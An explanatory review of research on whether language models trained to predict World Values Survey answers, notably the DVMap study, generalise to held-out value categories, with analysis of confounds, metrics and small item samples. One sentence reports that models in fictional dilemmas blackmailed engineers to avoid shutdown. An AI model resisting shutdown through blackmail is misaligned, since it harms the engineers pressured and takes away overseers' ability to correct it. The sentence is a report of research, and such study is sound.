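# Testing whether value-aligned language models infer unseen values or match words

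## What does the test ask of a model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. Researchers also use them to predict how a person would probably answer a survey question, given a description of that person. Further training on real survey answers can improve these predictions, sometimes even for questions on themes that the training left out. The model could have learned how one value relates to another, but familiar wording or a good guess at the usual answer can produce the same score.

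Suppose a model has learned how people answer a question about whether protecting the environment should come first, even if growth slows and some jobs are lost, or whether growth and jobs should come first. A tester then asks the model how the same people respond to the statement "It is a duty towards society to have children". Nothing in the training dealt with duties or children. Each question, with its answer options, is an item, and a person's answer is their stance. Items on one theme form a value category, and a category the tester excludes entirely from training is a held-out category. The model shows cross-value generalisation if training on some values improves its predictions on held-out ones.

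*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the pairing of environment and duty as an example of the reasoning its test should detect, although none of its 16 training items is about the environment.

### Two meanings of "value-aligned"

A model can be called "value-aligned" if it predicts the values of a particular person or group. Such a model should answer "agree" for a respondent who agrees and "disagree" for one who disagrees, and it need not favour either view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this aim. In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies. In distributional pluralism, the spread of the model's answers matches the spread in a target population. Both can be checked against what people actually answered.

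The other meaning concerns the model's own conduct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from that constitution, trained separate copies of four open models toward one value each, and measured how each copy then acted in scenarios where two values conflict. This measures a change in what the model does, and there is no respondent whose answer the model could get right or wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also deals with conduct. It starts from the observation that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

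A model that succeeds in one sense may not succeed in the other, and there is some evidence of this. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Suh and colleagues on predicting opinions without being given examples. Models that had gone through the usual training for good conduct did much worse than the same kind of model before that training. This makes sense if the training pushes a model toward the answer it ought to give, because the task is to report the answer somebody else gave.

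A study can use survey data to test either the values a model states as its own or its ability to predict other people's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used survey data to place 106 models in the same space of values as about 95,000 human respondents, and found the models clustered in a narrow region at the edge of the human range. This is evidence about the models' own stated values, but it does not show how well they would predict those of an Egyptian pensioner, for example. A model's stated values may also differ from its conduct, so *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores the values a model states separately from those it expresses in dialogue, and measures the gap.

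So a survey-prediction test gives evidence about whether a model has learned how people's values correlate. Experiments on the model's behavior would be needed to show whether training it toward honesty, for example, also makes it kinder or more cautious.

### The World Values Survey

Many prediction tests take their items and correct answers from the World Values Survey, an academic programme that has polled people around the world in waves since 1981. The most recent is Wave 7, nominally from 2017 to 2022. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents for this wave, from 66 countries and territories. Papers often give smaller figures because they used earlier releases. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), for example, used data from 94,728 participants in 64 countries and territories. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*,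 a final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan.

*World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, 2020) describes representative samples of each country's population aged 18 and over (16 in some places), typically with an effective size of 1,200. Every respondent gets the same 290 core questions. The first 259 cover attitudes, perceptions and some behaviour, and the other 31 record details such as sex, age, religion and income. Researchers use the answers to those 31 questions to build a demographic profile, the short description of a person that a model receives before it predicts.

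The World Values Survey questionnaire uses a four-step scale for how important family or work is, a five-step scale for agreement with the statement about children, and ten-point scales for life satisfaction and for whether divorce is justifiable. Other items allow only two answers. A blind guess is right half the time on the two-answer items and a tenth of the time on the ten-point ones, so raw accuracy is a poor way to compare categories.

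The questionnaire has thirteen thematic headings:

- social values, attitudes and stereotypes
- happiness and well-being
- social capital, trust and organisational membership
- economic values
- corruption
- migration
- security
- the postmaterialist index, which asks people to rank national goals
- science and technology
- religious values
- ethical values and norms
- political interest and participation
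- political culture and regimes

The headings differ greatly in size, with six questions under economic values and 49 under social capital. They also don't always match the themes a tester has in mind. The environment, for example, has no heading of its own. The question that sets it against economic growth is under economic values, while the questions about confidence in environmental organisations and membership of them are under social capital. A tester who holds out economic values as a block would leave the confidence and membership questions in the training data.

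### How a model learns the answers

One way to teach a model what people think about the environment is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, each example includes the desired answer. In preference training, a closely related method, each example pairs a better response with a worse one, and training shifts the model toward the better one. Liu and colleagues used both methods, with 5,000 synthetic prompts per value for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 pairs per value for preference training.

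In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhu and colleagues base the score mainly on whether the model's choice exactly matches the survey answer. A sound inference and a lucky guess get the same score, so the training itself does little to favor one way of reaching the answer over another.

Giving the model examples in the prompt doesn't change its weights. The tester writes that a respondent put the environment first, perhaps adds a few of their other answers, and then asks about the duty to have children. The model can use this information only while it remains in the prompt.

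The tester can also add written reasoning to any of these by telling the model to set out its steps first, for instance by weighing each option against the person's religion and income. The steps can change the answer because the model processes them before it answers. But a sensible-looking argument is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, since the model can write one for a choice it would have made anyway.

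Finally, researchers need some measure of how similar two items are. A text embedding turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with related content tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine distance is one minus that:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

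Cosine distance is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Of 2,145 possible pairs of values, Liu and colleagues dropped 116 whose descriptions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, because it is hard to write a conflict between two near-synonyms. But embedding distance mostly reflects topic and phrasing. "Having children is a duty" and "having children is not a duty" will usually be close together, even though anyone who accepts the first rejects the second.

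### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a German respondent put the environment first, and the model correctly predicts that this person disagrees that people have a duty to have children. How did the model reach that prediction?

The model may have inferred the answer from the person's other values or circumstances. It might have learned, for example, that people who would give up growth for the environment tend to rank personal choice above social obligation, and that such people see parenthood as a private matter. Or it might have started from the person's profile as young, not religious and highly educated. The most demanding version of this explanation is a causal chain, in which one belief or circumstance causes another, so changing an earlier link changes the later ones. Zhu and colleagues write of causal chains "between demographics and values", but their example runs from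 one value to another. A model could infer values from demographics without being able to infer one value from another.

The second possibility is a correlation that the model learned without any chain. Country alone can create one. In IHSN's *Protecting environment vs. Economic growth (Q111)* (2023), a page in the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, 63% of the 1,528 German respondents put the environment first; IHSN's count for Egypt is 32% of 1,200. On children the order reverses. IHSN's *Duty towards society to have children (Q37)* (2023) shows 23% of the Germans agreeing that it is a duty and 62% disagreeing, and in Egypt, again by IHSN's count, 65% agreed and 18% disagreed. (These are raw counts of interviews, without the weighting needed to describe a whole population.)

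When we pool the two countries, Germans make up 72% of the environment-first group but only 39% of the growth-first group. If the two answers are unrelated within each country, about 50% of the first group would reject the duty to have children, against 35% of the second. A model trained on the pooled data could learn this link and use it to predict answers, even though, under this assumption, a person's view of the environment doesn't help predict their view of children once we know their country. Country is a confound because it varies with both answers. This may not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions for these two countries. It becomes a problem when we apply the model to a population where the two views are related differently, or when we treat its success as proof of reasoning.

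Surface matching is the third candidate. Another item on the questionnaire reads "Work is a duty towards society". A model trained on it could reuse the usual response to "duty towards society" when the item is about having children. A similar sentence pattern with the same agreement scale might be enough, even without the shared phrase.

The model may also have known the common answer beforehand, since its original training text probably includes reports and articles on national attitudes. The most common response to the item is "disagree" in Germany and "agree" in Egypt. A rule that always gives the most common response would be right for 42% of the Germans and 34% of the Egyptians, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five options. Such a rule is a baseline, a simple predictor that shows how high a score can go without the ability being tested.

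These explanations can all be partly true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a tester changes only one thing.

| Source of the answer | Reword the item, keep its meaning | Make the German an Egyptian, keep the stance | Switch the stance to growth first, keep the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from values or circumstances | Prediction stays | Moves as far as country matters for this view | Moves only if the stance matters among otherwise similar people |
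| Correlation without a chain | Stays | Moves if the model learned the link through country | Moves by the pooled difference, even if there is no link within Germany |
| Surface matching | Can move | Stays | Stays, unless words in the stated stance trigger a match |
| Prior knowledge of common answers | Stays while the question remains recognisable | Moves to the usual Egyptian answer, or stays if the model knows only one answer for everybody | Stays |

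The tester could reword the statement as "People owe it to their community to raise a family". A stronger variant reverses it: "Nobody owes it to society to have children". A model that follows the meaning should now predict that our German agrees, while one that reacts to the words "society" and "children" may still predict disagreement. A shift after rewording doesn't prove surface matching, because models' answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. Zhang and colleagues put identical questions to two leading models five times each, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. On a subjective task, choosing an emoji for a tweet, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. The tester therefore also has to repeat the original wording and check whether rewording changes the answers more than repetition does.

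A test that changes the person described also needs a standard of comparison, since the model's prediction may shift too far or in the wrong direction. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) change one trait in a description, such as education or marital status, while holding country and the other listed traits fixed. They then compare the shift in the model's answers with the difference between matching groups of survey respondents. They warn against reading those differences as real-world causal effects. Education was not randomly assigned, and people who differ in schooling also differ in many other ways.

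The third change, to the known stance, most directly tests the claim that a model infers one value from another. It is also the easiest to leave out. When the model receives only a demographic profile and a question, as in Zhu and colleagues' design, the prompt contains no environmental view to switch. The tester can add one, or train a second copy of the model on data with the environmental answers reversed and see whether its predictions about children change. If they do not, the model was not using what it had learned about the environment to make those predictions.

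## How did the 2026 DVMap study test unseen values, and what do its results show?

DVMap, short for High-Consensus Demographic-Value Mapping, is a method of training a language model to predict a person's survey answers from a description of that person. Zhu and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The study covers only the prediction of people's values, not the model's own behavior. Zhu and colleagues argue that the trained model can apply what it learned to values that were not in its training data, and they published enough detail on individual items for others to check this argument.

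Much earlier work had simply told a model to answer like a typical citizen of some country. Zhu and colleagues objected that people within a country disagree too much for that. They measured the disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of people who choose option k. Entropy is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. The study seems to use natural logarithms, which give an even three-way split an entropy of 1.10. Nearly half of the questions in the US data had an entropy above 1.0.

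### From survey answers to training examples

DVMap replaces the country label with a profile of 11 traits: country, sex, stage of life, marital status, whether the person has children, income bracket, occupation, type of employer, education, religion, and the language spoken at home. Some of these are coarse. Income has three brackets and age has five stages.

Zhu and colleagues then dropped any combination of profile and item where respondents with that profile gave different answers, so every remaining combination has an entropy of 0. This filter removed about 9.2% of the samples. They call the remaining data "high-consensus".

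The filter does less than its name suggests, because only 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with any other. In the remaining 67.2%, the "group" is a single person, so there is no disagreement to detect. If the 9.2% is a share of all samples, about three-quarters of the data left after filtering comes from these single respondents. Their answers may be typical of people with the same profile or quite unusual, and the filter cannot separate the two.

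Strict filtering still seems to help. On a model with 4 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues compared it with a looser version that kept divided groups and used the majority answer. Accuracy was 47.9% with the strict filter, 46.5% with the loose one, and 44.3% for the untrained model.

The finished training corpus has 56,152 samples from ten countries: Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers 16 items. Six ask how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are in the respondent's life. The others deal with:

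- making one's parents proud
- whether men make better political leaders than women
- whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples
- happiness
- satisfaction with life as a whole
- satisfaction with the household's finances
- trust in people one knows personally
- confidence in the police
- corruption in one's country
- how secure one feels

For items with a ten-point scale, the researchers merged the points into low, medium and high.

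Each training example contains one profile, one item and one answer. No example includes two answers from the same person, so the model can learn a link between two values from this training only through the profile. For example, it might learn how religious Egyptians with children tend to answer each of two items. But if, among people with the same profile, those who trust their friends also tend to trust the police, the model has almost no way to learn this from the examples.

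### Three steps of reasoning and a right-or-wrong reward

The prompt tells the model to play the person in the profile and reason in three steps. The model first considers how the question relates to the person's identity and traits, then gives reasons for and against each option, and finally picks the option that fits best.

Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same question and the algorithm compares them with one another. DVMap uses eight attempts. An attempt earns 1 if its final choice exactly matches the survey answer and 0 otherwise, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The algorithm then converts each reward r into an advantage:

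advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Suppose three of the eight attempts match. Leaving formatting aside, each match gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each miss about −0.7, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce text like the matching attempts. If all eight match or all eight miss, the model learns nothing from the question because no attempt did better than another.

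Zhu and colleagues tried other versions on the 4-billion-parameter model. A reward with partial credit for near misses reached 46.3%, below the 47.9% of the all-or-nothing reward. Reinforcement learning with free reasoning instead of the three steps reached 46.2%. Giving the model the three steps without further training lowered its accuracy slightly, from 44.3% to 43.5%. So the steps help in combination with the training. It is unclear whether they help with unseen values in particular, because the study reports a single set of scores for each comparison.

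### What the scores measure

The study uses three measures. Accuracy is the share of predictions that exactly match the respondent's answer. It treats a near miss and a complete miss alike, so the researchers add Likert consistency, named after the graded scales common in surveys:

Likert consistency = 1 − average of |predicted − actual| / (K − 1)

K is the number of steps on the scale. If a person answers "trust completely" on a four-step scale and the model predicts "trust somewhat", the prediction is one step off and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model can score fairly well on this measure by staying close to common answers. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 74.3% on unseen values before DVMap training, though only 34.3% of its answers were exactly right.

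Wasserstein distance compares whole groups. For each step of the scale, it takes the share of predictions at or below that step and the corresponding share of real answers, and adds up the differences:

Wasserstein distance = Σ |predicted share up to step k − real share up to step k|

Lower scores are better. The measure doesn't account for who gave which answer, so a model could assign every answer to the wrong person and still get a perfect score if the totals were right.

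Improving accuracy can worsen Wasserstein distance. If 60 of 100 people with similar profiles agree with a statement and 40 disagree, a model that guesses "agree" at random 60% of the time reproduces the split, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A model that always predicts "agree" is right 60% of the time, so an exact-match reward favours it, even though it never predicts the minority answer and its Wasserstein distance is 0.4.

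### The seven test items

Zhu and colleagues built three test sets. The first has 6,240 samples with profiles absent from training, and the second has 7,973 samples from eight additional countries, such as Nigeria, Iran and Australia. Both reuse the 16 training items. Only the third set, with 7,340 samples, has new items, so only it can test cross-value generalisation.

The researchers describe this set as covering seven unseen value categories, but it has seven items under six labels, because two items are about child-rearing. They chose items close to the training items. Four are deliberately paired with a similar training item. The model trains on trust in people one knows and is tested on trust in strangers, and the other three pairs cover police and courts, two aspects of corruption, and two aspects of security. The items on child-rearing and on the duty to have children differ more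 from the training items, but they still extend the theme of family. All seven come from sections of the World Values Survey that also supplied training items.

The distances in the table are cosine distances between embeddings from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. The last column gives the change in performance after training, apparently in points of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues do not say which model showed these changes.

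| Test item | Nearest training item by distance | Distance to nearest | Average distance to all 16 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people met for the first time | Trust in people known personally | 0.0037 | 0.1055 | −6.0 |
| Confidence in the courts | Confidence in the police | 0.0043 | 0.0721 | +13.0 |
| Duty towards society to have children | Making one's parents proud | 0.0295 | 0.0671 | +1.1 |
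| How many state authorities are corrupt | Corruption in one's country | 0.0339 | 0.0961 | +3.2 |
| Hard work as a quality for children to learn | Importance of leisure | 0.0420 | 0.0743 | 0.0 |
| Independence as a quality for children to learn | Importance of leisure | 0.0480 | 0.0673 | +0.5 |
| Frequency of robberies in the neighbourhood | Importance of politics | 0.0635 | 0.0804 | +1.0 |

Neither the training items nor the prompts contain any view on the environment, so the design cannot test the paper's example of deducing societal duty from environmental stances. The profile does state the person's religion and whether they have children, and both plausibly matter for whether someone sees having children as a duty. A model could therefore improve on this item by making better use of the profile, without inferring the answer from any other value.

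Trust, institutional confidence, corruption and security are not truly held out, because the training items include a closely related item for each. The two child-rearing items and the duty item are closer to being held out. The average gain was 0.5 points on these three items, compared with 2.8 points on the four items deliberately chosen to be similar to training items.

### How much carried over

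Llama-3.2-3B is the one model for which the study gives exact scores on all three test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen profiles, familiar items | 36.2% | 49.0% | +12.8 |
| Unseen countries, familiar items | 36.9% | 48.4% | +11.5 |
| Unseen values | 34.3% | 36.3% | +2.0 |

Llama started from a similar level each time, so it had similar room to improve, but its gain on new items was about a sixth of its gain on new profiles. Most of what it learned was evidently tied to the 16 items. Part of this may be each item's usual answer, which would help with new people and new countries but not with new questions. The study has no simple baseline to show how large that part is.

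The proportions may differ in other models. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On unseen countries, these gained 16.2, 10.7, 2.8 and 5.3 points, so the larger two had less to gain even on familiar items. On unseen values, accuracy and Likert consistency rose at every size, but by less in the larger two models.

An independent study found a similar gap between old and new questions. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 174 questions from US opinion polls, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using a reward for exact matches. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 51.6% for new respondents on the same questions, but only from 51.5% to 53.5% on 65 unseen questions. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for Llama, because the untrained model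 already did much better on the unseen questions than on the training questions and may have had less room to improve.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used 15 questions from the World Values Survey itself for training and six for testing. GRPO with an accuracy reward barely changed the score of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 38.4% to 38.6%. Preference training on the same questions raised the same model's score by 14.6 points. DVMap's small gains may therefore be partly due to its training method, and a different method might generalize better to new questions. However, the two designs are not directly comparable, because Ziaei's profiles included summaries of each person's values and DVMap's do not.

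The one clear drawback Zhu and colleagues report is that Wasserstein distance on unseen values got slightly worse for the Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although it improved for the smallest ones. They consider this acceptable given the gains in accuracy. An exact-match reward would be expected to have this effect because, as Ma and colleagues point out, it encourages a model to concentrate on the most frequent answer. In Ziaei's study, the most accurate model, which was trained on survey answers by preference training, kept only half of the human spread of answers, and only 11% of it for Nigeria. Its Wasserstein distance still improved because its answers moved closer to the human ones on the whole. A narrower spread therefore doesn't always mean a worse fit, and the DVMap study does not show whether the larger models' answers narrowed.

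Someone who wants the most likely answer for one person can accept this drawback, but the larger models became slightly less useful for estimating how divided a population is on a new question.

### Seven items are very few

Recalculating from the item table above gives a mean change of +1.8 points across all seven items and −0.03 points without the item on confidence in the courts.

Such an average has two sources of uncertainty. The first is the number of respondents, and this uncertainty is fairly small here. If the 7,340 samples are spread evenly, each item has about 1,050, and the difference between two accuracy scores has a standard error of at most about two points. The changes of +13.0 and −6.0 are too large to be due to sampling chance, but the other five could easily be. Llama's overall gain of 2.0 points has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is probably real for these seven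 items.

The other kind comes from the choice of items, and adding respondents does not reduce it. Generalizing to unseen values means treating the seven items as a sample of all the items a tester might have held out. The 95% interval for the mean change is then −3.4 to +7.1 points, which is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or some harm.

### Why did trust fall and confidence rise?

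The two large changes come from the two test items closest to a training item. In both pairs, the wording is nearly the same, but people answer the two items differently.

King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023) gives figures for both trust items in 24 countries. In China, 88% completely or somewhat trust people they know personally, and 13% trust people they meet for the first time. The figures are 85% and 11% in Japan, and 94% and 34% in Germany. The report covers nine of DVMap's ten training countries, all except India. In all nine, most people trust those they know, but the United Kingdom is the only one where more than half (52%) trust strangers.

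In the US data for the training item, 62% of the 2,596 respondents trust people they know "somewhat" and 29% "completely", according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). A model rewarded for such answers learns to choose from the trusting end of the scale. If it does the same when asked about trust in strangers, it will be wrong about most people in most countries.

Zhu and colleagues explain the 6-point drop in roughly this way. They call it negative transfer, meaning that training on some items made the model worse on others, and they think the model probably overfitted to the high trust that people place in those they know. This explanation is plausible, and King's College London's analysis also supports the idea that the two items measure different things. It distinguishes "bonding" trust, within one's own circle, from "bridging" trust, toward outsiders such as strangers and foreigners.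 China, Egypt, Iran and South Korea combine high bonding trust with low bridging trust.

Performance on the courts question, however, rose by 13 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a consistent "value logic", in which a person's view of one authority is a good guide to their view of another. They may well be right. But a model that copied its police answers to the courts question because the two questions look alike would also do well, as long as people do answer them alike. The same copying would produce the loss on strangers, so it could account for both of the large changes in the table.

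That doesn't prove that the model was matching words. It may have inferred from one value that the people in these profiles are generally trusting, then wrongly applied that idea to another value. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need pairs of questions that are worded differently but that people answer alike.

### What distance between texts can and cannot explain

To find the source of the gains, Zhu and colleagues compared them with the two distances in the table. The gains correlate more strongly with average distance to the training items (r = −0.451) than with distance to the nearest one (r = −0.198). Both correlations are negative, so items closer to the training set tended to gain more. The researchers conclude that the model's success comes mainly from alignment with the overall semantic structure of the value questions, rather than from rote memorisation.

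With seven items, these correlations are too uncertain to support that. For the larger one, the p-value is about 0.31: if gain and distance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up in about three out of ten such samples. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.46. Leaving out a single item also changes the picture completely, as this recalculation shows:

| Items included | Correlation of gain with average distance | Correlation of gain with nearest distance |
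|---|---|---|
| All seven | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Without trust in strangers | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| Without confidence in the courts | −0.49 | +0.68 |

Removing the item on strangers eliminates the correlation that the researchers rely on and makes nearness to a single training item look decisive. Removing the item on courts instead makes that nearness look harmful. Neither result is credible, and together they show only how much the findings depend on individual items.

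Trust in strangers has such influence because, of all seven items, it is the closest to a single training item but the furthest from the training set on average. It also has the worst result, so it strengthens the correlation with average distance and weakens the one with nearest distance.

A test with hundreds of items would remove the statistical problem, but a more basic one would remain, because either distance could predict the gains under either explanation. A model that matches words could copy from the most similar item or combine what it learned from many slightly similar items. A model that infers values could likewise rely on one closely related value or on a broad pattern across all 16.

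Items with similar wording also tend to express similar values. *semanticfa* (2026) introduces software for analysing questionnaires from their text alone. In its worked example, which compares all 1,225 pairs of items in a psychological inventory, the textual similarity of two items correlated at 0.46 with how strongly 874,434 respondents' answers to them were related. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings recover the dimensions of value questionnaires on par with human data. So even a model that had learned how values relate to each other would still tend to do better on items whose wording resembles the training items.

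Wording may also affect the human answers. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) notes that people may respond similarly to similarly worded items even if the items measure different things. Some of the correlation between two survey questions could therefore come from their phrasing.

Embeddings are a poor guide to values when similarity in wording doesn't match similarity in values. The inventory in *semanticfa* includes pairs of opposed items on the same theme. People's answers to these pairs correlated negatively, at −0.34 on average, while their answers to pairs on different themes were almost unrelated. But mean textual similarity was about the same for both kinds of pair (0.58 and 0.57), so the embeddings did not distinguish opposed items from unrelated ones.

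Some of the distances in DVMap are odd. Zhu and colleagues chose the item on robberies as a neighbour of the one on feeling secure, but by their measure the robberies item is closest to the training item on the importance of politics. Both child-rearing items were meant to extend the theme of family, but they are closest to the item on the importance of leisure. This is probably because the wording overlaps, since the child-rearing items are about what is "especially important" for children to learn and the leisure item is about how important leisure is in one's life.

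*Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) proposes a way to check an embedding for this kind of problem before relying on it. Two questions about the same concept in different words should be closer together than two questions about different concepts in the same words. Zhu and colleagues report no such check. The trust items suggest that their embeddings might do poorly on it, since "people you know personally" and "people you meet for the first time" have nearly identical embeddings.

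### Changing a person's income

Zhu and colleagues also ran a test meant to show that DVMap had captured a causal link from demographics to values. They took profiles with a high or low income, switched the income to the opposite level, and left the other ten traits unchanged, which produced 5,446 pairs of profiles. They then measured how often the predicted answer changed, which they call the value flip rate.

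After DVMap training, the model changed its answers on matters unrelated to money, such as religion and trust, less often when a person's income changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the model considers the whole person and does not simply react to income. Their example is a retired, middle-aged Russian widow with a low income. The original and trained models both predict that she is "rather happy". When her income changes to high, the original model switches to "very happy", while the trained model stays with "rather happy" on the grounds that "very happy" may be too optimistic for a widow.

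That is a sensible reason, and the original model may have been too quick to equate money with happiness. But there is no correct answer to compare with, because the survey contains only the low-income widow's reply, and nobody knows what she would have said if she were rich. The right number of changed answers is also unknown. It is presumably above zero, since income does go along with some values, yet a model that ignored income entirely or gave everybody the same answer would have a perfect flip rate of zero. A lower rate could therefore mean that the model has learned when income matters, or that it has learned to pay less attention to income in general.

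Some of the flips may also be random variation unrelated to income. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more uniform, which alone would lower the flip rate. The study reports no repeat runs on unchanged profiles to show how many flips to expect by chance.

The written reasoning in the example is not very reassuring either, because it contains an error about the widow's work. Her profile lists her as retired and her type of employer as private business or industry. DVMap's explanation describes her as retired but also as running a private business. The reward does not penalise such mistakes.

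The test would be more informative with a comparison to real respondents, like the one Luo and colleagues made for other traits. Even then, it would be evidence only about how the model uses a profile. The cases Zhu and colleagues discuss concern happiness, religion, trust and finances, which are all among the training items, so the test adds little evidence about unseen values.

### The authors' own remedy

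Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the failure on trust in strangers. They conclude that similar wording usually helps a model transfer what it has learned, but can do harm when the values behind two questions differ. Their item table fits this account, but two striking pairs are little evidence for it, and the researchers judged which pairs share a "value logic" after seeing the results.

They propose adding contrasting examples to the training, meaning questions that look alike but on which people's values differ. The two trust items would be an obvious choice. A model that gave the same answer to both for a typical Chinese respondent would get at least one wrong and lose the reward. To avoid this, it would have to use the few words that distinguish friends from strangers.

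This seems a good idea, and it addresses the weakness that the results show most clearly. But success on the trained pairs would not be enough, because the model could memorise that strangers get less trust than friends. The tester would have to keep some pairs out of training, including both similarly worded questions that people answer differently and differently worded questions that they answer alike. DVMap's seven items contain one clear case of the first kind, and the model got worse on it.

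## How else can a whole value category be held out?

DVMap's training data included questions closely related to most of its test items. A stricter test would remove the whole theme from training. For views on trust, that means every question about trusting anybody. Other researchers have held out more than Zhu and colleagues did, or have withheld a person's answers from the prompt instead of from the training data. The meaning of their results depends heavily on which questions or answers they left in.

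### Four ways to split a survey

| What the tester holds out | Example | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | Train on "It is a duty towards society to have children", test on "People owe it to their community to raise a family" | Answers to the same question |
| One item | Train on confidence in the police, test on confidence in the courts | Answers to other items on the theme |
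| A whole category | Train on everything except trust and confidence | Other values, the demographic profile, and related items under other headings |
| A whole survey | Train on one institute's polls, test on another's | Any training question that resembles a test question |

The rows run roughly from easiest to hardest, but the last one, a new survey, can be out of place. A new survey changes the wording, answer scales and respondents but often keeps the themes, so it can be an easier test than a missing category.

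Cross-value generalisation can be tested only if the model gets no answers to the new question. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) calls this setting "generation" and distinguishes it from "enhancement", where researchers collect a few answers to the new question and train the model on them.

The category split can be written down exactly. Let c(q) be the category of item q, y(i, q) the answer of person i to that item, and d(i) the person's demographic profile. To hold out category k, the tester lets the model see only

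d(i), and y(i, q) for items with c(q) ≠ k

and then scores its predictions of

y(i, q) for items with c(q) = k

If the tester also trains the model on other people's answers, the tester must remove category k from those answers too. Repeating the procedure with each category in turn gives a leave-one-out test.

The weak point is c, the rule that assigns items to categories. Testers usually take it from the questionnaire's headings, which can split a single theme across categories, as the World Values Survey does with the environment and religion. Its "religious values" heading includes belief in God and hell, prayer, and attendance at services. But the items on how important religion is in one's life and on having neighbours of a different religion are under social values. Confidence in religious institutions is under social capital, and the person's denomination is among the demographic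 questions. A tester who hides "religious values" therefore still tells the model a good deal about the person's religion. This is called leakage, because information about the held-out category reaches the model by another route.

A model that predicts belief in hell from the importance of religion is making a reasonable but short inference within a single theme. This isn't evidence that the model can predict economic views from religious ones.

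### IndieValueCatalog tests new items in familiar categories

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog by turning the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". A language model reads 50 to 200 statements from one person. For each of 39 further questions, it then picks the statement that this person would most likely agree with.

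The 39 questions consist of three from each of the survey's 13 categories. Jiang and colleagues drew up three such sets and averaged the results over them, using 800 people whom they had set aside for testing. (Three categories have only six questions each, so for these the third set repeats the first.)

Each set takes only three questions from a category, so the prompt can still include the person's answers to the others. In one set, the model has to predict how important family, friends and leisure are to a person, and the prompt may include how important politems, work and religion are to them. Removing the 39 test questions from the dataset's 253 leaves 214, so a model that receives 200 statements sees about 93% of the person's remaining answers. Three of the nine questions on corruption are in the test, and a prompt with 200 statements includes, on average, between five and six of the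 other six. With 50 statements, the average falls to between one and two.

The design tests new items but not new categories. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.8% with no statements to 63.5% with 200, but we can't tell from this whether the useful statements came from the same category as the test items or from others.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o statements from a single value category at a time and tested it on all the others. They report that one category sometimes predicted another "surprisingly well". This is the closest the study comes to testing cross-value generalisation.

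The versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the dataset had already seen the 39 questions, because their training examples covered all 253 questions, as answered by other people. Their scores show how well they predict new people's answers, but provide little evidence about unseen values.

### ExpertIVS hides one dimension at a time

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, came much closer to a true category split. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write profiles of 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. For each profile, thirteen prompts told Gemini to act as an expert, such as a criminologist or a sociologist of religion, and summarise the person's answers under one of the survey's headings. A fourteenth prompt covered the demographic details. Gemini then read the whole profile and filled in the questionnaire as that person.

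In the main test, the researchers removed each of the 13 value summaries in turn and had the model answer the questions under the removed heading. They compared this with Jiang and colleagues' format, a plain list of statements, with the same heading removed. They did not train the model, so the test concerns what a model can infer from a prompt.

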